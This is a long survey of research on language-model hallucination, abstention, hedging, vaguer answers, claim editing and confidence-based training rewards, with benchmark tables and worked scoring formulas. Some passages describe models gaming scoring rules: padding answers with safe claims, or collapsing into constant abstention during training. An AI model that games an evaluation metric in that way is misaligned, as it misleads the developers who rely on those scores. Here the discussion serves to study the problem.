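| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check improved every model's net score but reduced its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty helped even without the check, most of all for Grok 4, which suggests that the models took the penalty into account, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question.

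Kalai and colleagues report that, with an open rubric, their method helps even when errors carry no penalty. But in that case they used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, so the result doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

The main limitation of these tests, which their designers acknowledge, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question. A model might follow stated penalties for wrong answers perfectly and still misjudge how sure it needs to be before answering a question about the dose of a medicine.

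### Why accuracy and hallucination rates disagree

Kalai and colleagues want to change the main tests because separate hallucination tests have had little influence. The test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception, because it now counts for 15% of a widely followed index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

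According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The headline figure is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is a penalty of 1 point, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The firm also reports two other figures:

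- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these, apart from small rounding errors.

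| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

The two models differ more in how they handled the questions they didn't get right than in how many they got right. Fable 5.1 usually answered those questions anyway, while Carbon usually left them unanswered. Of Fable 5.1's answers that were either correct or incorrect, about a quarter were incorrect, so its hallucination rate of 69% is not the share of its answers that were false.

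Which model did better depends on the penalty. On these figures, the two would tie if each wrong answer cost about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%. Fable 5.1 would win at lower thresholds and Carbon at higher ones. (This assumes that neither model would change its answers if it knew the penalty.)

The hallucination rate is a poor target on its own, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In the November results from Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score.

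The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, although it has made no new errors.

This affects the firm's index, which uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead of the net score. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and the share of non-hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate) has 5%. How confident a model must be for one more guess to be worthwhile therefore depends on how well it is already doing. A model with 30% right and 10% wrong gains by guessing whenever it is more than about 44% confident. One with 80% right and 5% wrong should guess only above about 87%, because each new error adds much more to its hallucination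 rate. It seems hard to justify requiring more confidence from a model merely because it knows more.

When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic led because its models had low hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's models led on accuracy and Google's had the lowest hallucination rates. The firm has changed the questions since, so the scores aren't comparable, but the new rankings suggest that a company's models can become much bolder or more cautious within a year.

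### When some errors cost more than others

If a test gives every wrong answer the same penalty, a mistake on a practice algebra problem counts as much as a wrong drug dose. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) rated how serious an error would be on each of 15,000 questions. They showed language models four questions at a time, asked which failure would have the worst consequences and which the mildest, and converted these choices into a numerical scale. Half the questions have an answer, and the other half call for a refusal, for example because they rest on a contradiction or leave out necessary information.

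A right answer earns 1 point, and so does refusing a question that has no proper answer. A wrong answer loses the cost of that error, *L*. Refusing an answerable question also loses points, 2 in the main results, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. If a model knows that a question is answerable, it should answer when:

*p* ≥ (*L* − 2)/(1 + *L*)

If the penalty for an error is 5 points, the threshold is 3/6, or 50%. At 11 points, it is 9/12, or 75%. At 2 points, it is 0, so even a guess with no chance of being right is no worse than a refusal. Without the penalty for needless refusals, the formula becomes *L*/(1 + *L*), the same threshold that Kalai and colleagues use.

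Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and gave each an overall score from 0 to 1. The results below are for models running without extended reasoning.

| Model | Right answers to answerable questions | Correct refusals | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

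GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of all 20 models but came 14th on utility. It did better than Gemini 3.6 Flash on subjects with small penalties for errors, but lost more on subjects with large penalties and on questions it should have refused. Extended reasoning didn't reliably improve utility. It raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions from 60% to 74%, but cut its correct refusals from 82% to 58%, and its utility fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

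The ranking depends heavily on the mix of questions. If a model thinks there is an even chance that a question has no proper answer, refusing becomes more attractive, and the threshold for answering when an error loses 5 points rises from 50% to 75%. Half the questions in UtilityBench call for refusal, which is probably far more than in ordinary use, so the test favours cautious models. Language models set the penalties, although Lei and colleagues compared a sample of them with human judgements. The method is the useful part, because a hospital could put in its own penalties and mix of questions.

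How much harm an error does also depends on whether the person asking is likely to doubt the answer. Hale (2026), in *'For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important'*, reported on research suggesting that people place too much confidence in AI and do too little critical thinking. If that is right, many users will act on a wrong answer without checking it. This is a reason to penalise wrong answers more heavily than for users who treat each answer as one opinion among several.

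### Hedged answers

Right, wrong and silent are not the only options, since a speaker can also hedge. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included hedged answers in a ranking of outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues summarise the December 2025 version more briefly, as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, and it is, because it fits any penalty for errors above zero. A model could follow it whether its threshold for answering was 1% confidence or 99%.

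The longer ranking doesn't determine when to hedge either. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 points. With a credence of *p*, a confident answer has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, and a hedged one has half that. So whenever a hedged answer beats silence, a confident answer beats both, and hedging is never the best choice.

If a confident wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the expected score for a confident answer becomes 4*p* − 3. The model should then stay silent below 50% confidence, hedge between 50% and about 83%, and answer flatly above that. Both sets of points fit the ranking, but only the second gives the model a reason to hedge. Anyone who wants hedged answers from a system has to penalize confident errors much more than hedged ones.

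Few tests treat hedged answers separately, but in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) sorted replies into abstentions, hedged answers, unqualified right answers and unqualified wrong answers. They used 3,000 questions they didn't expect a model to be able to answer. Some asked about things that don't exist or events after the model's training, and others about very obscure facts or details missing from a document.

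The overall measure combines three scores: the share of replies that abstain or hedge, the share that avoid an unqualified falsehood, and a comparison of the model's stated confidence with its accuracy when it gives an unqualified answer. Nearly all of the 14 models in the main analysis were very good at finding details that a document contained, but their overall scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, so this skill evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will indicate when a detail is missing.

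The first two scores give full marks to a model that answers "I don't know" every time, so they are useful only alongside a test of the model's knowledge. The first also penalizes a model for correctly stating an obscure fact without hedging, which the Model Spec ranks as the best outcome. All hedged answers get the same score, whether they are true or false.

### Checking everyday answers by hand

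Many everyday questions don't have a single short answer that a program can mark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers and data scientists scored the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on public questions.

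Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer might be accurate for a reader in England but mislead a reader in Scotland. If a test marks answers only as right or wrong, its designers have to choose between these readers or name the place in the question, and naming the place removes the difficulty the chatbot faced.

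Twenty-two questions are too few to rank chatbots reliably, but asking them daily can reveal errors that a single run would miss. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer. If a chatbot's answer changes between days but the facts don't, at least one of the answers was probably a guess. Kalai and colleagues tested a method that also uses inconsistency as a sign of guessing, by comparing two answers to one question. A person who asks only once sees a single confident reply and can't make that comparison.

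## Answering less precisely when unsure

A speaker who doesn't know the exact date of an event can often say "in the 1880s" instead of guessing "on 4 May 1886" or staying silent. Tests that compare each answer with a single reference answer usually give no credit for the vaguer answer. Since 2024, researchers have developed tests that do, and methods that make language models answer more vaguely when unsure.

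A vaguer answer can also be clearer than a hedged one. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves open whether the speaker doubts the day, the month or the year. "In 1879" suggests that the speaker is sure of the year but not of the rest.

### Accepting answers at several levels of detail

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) describe asking ChatGPT several times in December 2023 when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right, so the model seems to have had some correct information that an ordinary test would miss.

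Their test, GRANOLA QA, gives each question a list of accepted answers, from most to least specific. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, it accepts "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". It then calculates two scores:

- **Accuracy** is the share of answers that match any level on the list, leaving out replies of "I don't know".
- **Informativeness** is 1 for a match at the most specific level and shrinks by a constant factor with each level below it. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both get 0.

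A model's expected informativeness is therefore its credence in an answer multiplied by a factor that depends on the level of detail. This has the same form as Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for good guesses, and both encourage guessing because they don't penalize errors. Suppose each step down in detail halves the credit, and a model is 50% confident of Westcliff-on-Sea and 90% confident of Essex. Naming the town has an expected score of 0.5 and naming the county 0.45, so the model should name the town, even though it has an even chance of being wrong.

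Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a method for producing vaguer answers. The model answers a question several times, and a language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all the replies, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. The three wrong dates for Bils would become "1958".

They tested this on 12,452 questions with Google's PaLM 2 models. The medium-sized model was wrong 50% of the time when answering normally. Both DRAG and instructions to admit ignorance cut this to between 35% and 37%. With DRAG, about 20% of the answers were correct but less specific, and 7% were "I don't know". With instructions to admit ignorance, about 5% were correct but less specific, and about 20% were "I don't know".

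For little-known subjects, accuracy fell steeply when only the most specific answer counted, but levelled off when coarser ones counted too. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know coarse facts even about obscure people, but acknowledge that coarse answers may just be easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" just because a name sounds Russian. That answer may score well even if the model lacks good grounds to assert it.

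### Training a model to choose the level

DRAG needs several answers to every question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained four open models, with between 1.2 and 31 billion parameters, to choose the right level of detail in a single answer. Most of their training questions asked when and where well-known people were born and died. They asked a model each question 20 times and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 replies shared. They then trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if there was no such value. The target depended on whether the replies agreed, not whether they were correct, so a model that consistently made the same mistake would learn to keep making it.

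Their score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention. A correct date earns between 0 and 1 point, depending on how far it narrows down a 1,000-year period on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the resulting credit and how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected score than abstaining.

| Answer | Credit if correct | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
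| exact day | 1 | 50% |
| year | 0.54 | 65% |
| decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| century | 0.18 | 85% |

A vaguer answer requires more confidence because it scores fewer points if right and is penalized just as much if wrong. A model that is certain of the year should add the exact day only if it is more than 77% confident of the day. The score doesn't depend on how close a wrong answer is, so a date that is off by a day is penalized as much as one that is off by a century.

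Training raised accuracy on dates by between 9 and 42 percentage points, with the largest gain for the smallest model. But vaguer answers are more often correct, so some gain was almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison is with a rule that gives every answer at the same level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose that level after seeing the test results, which favours the rule. They report that training still beat it for the three smaller models, which suggests that those models had learned to match detail to confidence rather than just to be vague.

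### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer contains many claims, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to edit such answers so that a chosen share of them, say 80%, should contain no errors at all. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a sample of checked cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. The procedure is as follows:

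1. The model answers a set of calibration questions, and a language model splits each answer into claims.
2. The method gives each claim a confidence score. The best version has the model write five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
3. People check every claim. For each answer, the method finds its safe threshold, the lowest score at which deleting everything below it removes all the errors, and at which any stricter cut-off would also be safe.
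4. The method sorts these safe thresholds and picks one high enough for the chosen share of answers.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below that threshold and joins the rest into a text.

With 49 calibration questions and a target of 80%, the method picks the 40th-lowest threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 50 places in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold is therefore 40 in 50, or 80%.

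This reasoning assumes that the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they were equally likely to come in any order. The assumption fails if users start asking about subjects that the calibration questions didn't cover. Even when it holds, the 80% is an average over all questions, so answers about famous people might nearly always be correct while those about obscure people often contain errors. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. In tests with small sets, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across sets.

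The guarantee does not depend on good confidence scores. Even with random scores, the method would meet its target, because an empty answer counts as correct, but it would have to delete far more content. The guarantee therefore does not cover how much content remains.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims themselves. For biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of answers without errors from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points, and for mathematics problems, removing about a tenth produced a similar gain.

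These percentages don't show whether the user still got an answer. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name, and the method kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. That doesn't help someone who wanted the American football player. Similarly, the method may remove only the last line of a solution to a mathematics problem, which is the line that gives the answer.

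### Replacing claims instead of deleting them

Mohri and Hashimoto's method only deletes claims, but their mathematics also allows claims to be weakened. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) did this in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They sampled 100 answers to each question from a small Llama model, started with the most common one, and added similar answers step by step. They had GPT-4o write a claim that covered each enlarged set, and used calibration to determine how large the set had to be for a given accuracy.

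Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and stayed within the guaranteed range. Asking the model to be less specific worked badly because the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". But the trained version could also produce claims that were hard to get wrong and told the reader almost nothing. As the required confidence rose, "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" became "in the year 1994" and finally "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

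Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, compared replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones to deleting them. In their method, a model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, it writes a series of progressively less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold, or deletes the claim if none does. They tested five models on requests for biographies and on questions about 38 other subjects. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, the error rate was lower than with deletion by a relative 20.7% for the biographies and 13.2% for the other questions. Most of the benefit seems to come from weakening doubtful claims in any way, since the method's advantage over letting the model rewrite each one freely was only 7% to 8%.

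*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports a smaller advantage. Their method either keeps each claim, replaces it with one vaguer version or omits it. They applied it to 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. The utility score is an average over all the original claims, with 1 point for a supported claim, 0.6 for a supported vaguer version and −1 for an unsupported claim.

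| Method | Claims kept in some form | Share of those supported | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or drop the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Replace or delete | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Dropping whole answers did worse than no editing, because it discarded so many good claims. But replacing claims with weaker ones did little better than just deleting them. The published figures imply that the method weakened only about 260 claims and deleted 620. Few claims need weakening when more than 92% are already supported.

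Editing claims one at a time can also mislead. In an example from Goren and colleagues, a model wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a campaign for research into the disease ALS, had raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90%, the edited text kept the $2.8 million and left out the $115 million. A reader would conclude that the campaign had raised a small fraction of the sum in the first draft, and a system that checks each claim separately can't detect this.

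### Stating more than the evidence supports

Language models also make the opposite error and broaden claims that their sources had carefully limited. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three changes:

- from a claim about particular people or quantities to a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective"
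- from the past tense, which describes what happened in a study, to the present
- from a finding to a recommendation

In one case, a trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This broader claim could affect how a doctor treats someone.

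Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained broad conclusions of these kinds. The table shows how many more of the summaries contained them, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

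Across the models tested, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seems to have helped Claude. Expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of those articles as in the experts' summaries.

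Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee count are not errors. A summary that turns "did not result in" into "does not" may be justified if the study being summarized was a good one. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original text, without judging whether the evidence supported the broader claim. That is a fair standard for a summary, but the figures probably overstate how often readers would be misled.

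The models are also from early 2025 or before. More recently, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested current models on 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems showed a gap of this kind, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. They also overstated what related papers had established, though they recognized most of these overstatements when asked to check the papers separately. When answers were built from the model's own judgement and these checks, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question unstudied rose from 8% to 95%. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in how the models write answers, not in what they can work out.

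Overgeneralizing is easy to confuse with being vague, because both remove detail. Taking the day and month out of "born on 1 December 1958" leaves a weaker claim, which the original entails, but taking "over 26 weeks" out of a claim about a drug leaves a stronger one. A method that makes uncertain claims "more general" is safe only if it checks that the old claim entails the new one. In another of Goren and colleagues' examples, a draft attributed infections in the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak to contact with infected animal blood or tissue in laboratories. The most cautious rewrite added that the virus "spreads by direct human-to-human contact", which may be true but doesn't follow from the draft.

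### Measuring how much an answer says

Each of these studies needs a measure of content, and the measures differ in how well they track what the user asked.

| Study | Measure of content | Tied to the question? | How a model could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | share of claims kept | no | adding safe claims to the first draft |
| Yona and colleagues | level of the matching answer | yes | giving near-trivial answers that the list accepts |
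| Ellinger and Groh | how far a date or place narrows the possibilities | yes | hardly at all, since each question asks for one fact |
| Goren and colleagues | how few people or things each claim fits, added up | no | adding true but irrelevant details |
| Huang and colleagues | 1, 0.6 or 0 points per claim | no | replacing doubtful claims with near-truisms |

The number of claims is the easiest measure to inflate. As with Romero's laboratory report, safe but unhelpful claims raise the score, such as the claim that the subject of a biography had parents. Giving fixed points per claim has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues' score would give 0.6 to either "born in 1994" or "born on a day that is not a typical birthdate" as a replacement for an exact date, as long as the evidence supported it.

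Goren and colleagues' measure deals with this kind of padding. It compares the number of people a claim fits with the number of people in the public database Wikidata, again on a logarithmic scale. "Born in London" fits about 20,000 of 12.4 million people and scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits about 135,000 and scores 0.28, while "is a person" scores 0. On a sample of 100 claims, these scores correlated at 0.80 with scores based on a human's estimates of the same numbers. However, the measure reflects only how rare a claim is, so a person's shoe size might score higher than their profession, even if the user had asked what they did for a living.

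Length is also a poor measure of precision. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how finely a text describes something from how much information it contains. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" contains more information than its first half, but doesn't identify the skateboarder any more precisely. In the paper's tests, sorting answers by level of detail using word count was right about half the time, no better than chance. The paper's own measure, which uses a model of how general different concepts are, was right 84% of the time for unrelated answers and 89% for answers to the same question. It needs no reference answer, but that also means it can't check whether a specific name is correct or relevant.

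Granuscore also works less well on ordinary sentences. When Ellinger and Groh had two people compare the level of detail in pairs of models' answers, word count matched their final judgements better than Granuscore did, and combining both measures worked best. The two people initially agreed on only 68% of the pairs, so even human judgements of detail are fairly noisy.

Another option is to judge which answer is more useful, which takes the question into account. Goren and colleagues had language models compare 100 edited answers with the unedited ones. They didn't tell the models which was which, and instructed them not to favour an answer for its length. The models preferred the edited answer in 58 cases and the unedited one in 21, with 21 ties. A person who rated 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

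But for GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models, the judges preferred the unedited answers in 12 cases and the edited ones in 3, often because both were about equally correct and the unedited one contained more information. A threshold that improves a weak model's answers can therefore make a stronger model's worse, so developers need to set it again for each new model.

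## Training models to state their confidence or decline

Developers can also train a model so that its answers need less editing afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, the usual reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Like most tests, this favours guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer. Since 2024, researchers have tried rewards based on the model's stated confidence or on what a reader learns, and rewards for saying "I don't know".

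### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A Brier score makes a bad reward on its own, because a model can get full marks by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine it with the usual mark for correctness. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

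reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average of *c* is *p*, and the expected Brier penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so:

expected reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

When the model states its confidence honestly, the last term is zero, leaving *p*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The speaker who half remembers the news about Pluto expects to score 0.36 for "8 planets, 60% sure", 0.09 for "9 planets, 30% sure" and 0 for "9 billion planets, 0% sure".

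This result would not hold for some proper scores. With a logarithmic penalty on the stated confidence, "8 planets, 60% sure" has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, so the absurd answer would get a higher reward. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues' guarantee covers only scores that have one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also trained a version on mathematics problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

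| Training and test questions | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, usual reward | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA for both | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, then six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics for both | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, then five other tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

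The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by an average of more than 20 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right, so its stated confidence levels were inconsistent with the rules of probability, which credences should follow.

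The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

A low calibration error doesn't make confidence scores useful, since a model that is right 62% of the time could say "62%" after every answer and have no calibration error. A better measure is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. This figure was 69% on HotpotQA and 67% on mathematics. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model only to judge the answers of the model trained with the usual reward, and it reached 78% on mathematics.

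### Rewarding what a reader learns

A single number is not much help with a paragraph that makes ten claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had already proposed a way to score whole passages. Earlier work had tried to match the wording of single claims to their chance of being right. Band and colleagues instead called a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated forecasts from it. Their training works as follows:

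1. They take a trivia question with a known answer and ask the model for a paragraph about its subject.
2. A reader sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability to each answer the paragraph suggests.
3. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

During training the reader is another language model, because human forecasts would cost too much. Band and colleagues first sampled many paragraphs on each subject and trained the writing model on summaries that stated how often each claim appeared.

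This reward scores the reader's forecast rather than the truth of each sentence. A paragraph of selected truths scores badly if it leads the reader to a wrong forecast, and "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" scores fairly well if one of the two is right. Silence scores badly because the reader learns nothing. Naming an absurd answer doesn't help the model under the logarithmic score, which depends only on the reader's credence in the true answer.

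Quizzing a reader is also a natural way to detect paltering, but Band and colleagues ask only one question about each paragraph, so the paragraph could mislead the reader about everything else without losing reward. The score also depends on the reader. In the evaluations, Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, whereas a real reader might distrust a claim or overlook a caveat.

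Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way and compared it with versions trained only for factual accuracy. Its readers' forecasts were much better calibrated and at least about as accurate, whether the readers were people or language models. When the readers were language models, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. The model also wrote better-calibrated biographies, although it had not been trained to write them. Band and colleagues think its biographies were more accurate partly because it made less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

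The main studies that followed in 2025 scored the model's own statements instead of a reader's forecasts. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution, although they could check only the final answer during training. One version multiplied these confidences to get a confidence in the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution even if every step is overconfident. Another version used the lowest confidence instead and worked better for single steps, giving right steps higher confidence than wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 74% for multiplication and 72% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

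### Rewarding "I don't know"

The other approach is to reward abstention directly. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 1 point for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". The second column below gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The other columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

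| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained, no such option | – | 67.5 / 32.5 / – | 46.8 / 53.2 / – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

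At −0.5, neither model could gain by abstaining, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 22 points, but its right answers also fell by almost 20 points. The untrained model, when given an "I don't know" option, had answered 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. The trained model does better than this only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1 point.

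The rewards help explain why Granite collapsed into constant abstention. Always abstaining earned it 0.3 per question, while answering everything at its original accuracy would have earned about −0.06. A model that could tell which answers it was sure of would have earned more by giving only those, but training did not produce that policy.

Granite failed in the opposite way on mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. It said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them before training and to none after training at −0.25. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a reply that a model almost never gives. Jha and colleagues then added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which they trained the model on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". With this stage, wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, and right ones from 50% to 35%. Replacing the answers to questions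 the model had got wrong, instead of a random selection, gave worse results, perhaps because there were too many of them. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences in these figures mean little.

### Following a threshold that the user sets

Each of these rewards trains a model to one level of caution, but users need different levels. Wu and colleagues stated a randomly chosen threshold in each training question and adjusted the penalty to match, but the model still abstained about equally often at every threshold.

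They therefore trained the model to state its confidence, and applied the threshold afterwards with a simple rule. To derive the reward, they gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining at threshold *t*. A model that states confidence *q* then answers at every threshold up to *q* and abstains above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one −*q*², which is the reward Damani and colleagues used. The Brier term in that reward therefore rewards a model for serving cautious and bold users equally well.

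On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 90% of the time, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model was trained only on mathematics, and it did less well on the factual questions of SimpleQA. It got only 6% of them right, and its calibration error of 0.46 means it was far too confident, though Wu and colleagues note that the error was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

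*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) explained why stating the threshold had failed. The usual training algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and earn 1 point each, and half are wrong. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1. If it loses 9 points, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1. A larger penalty therefore affects training only in the few groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

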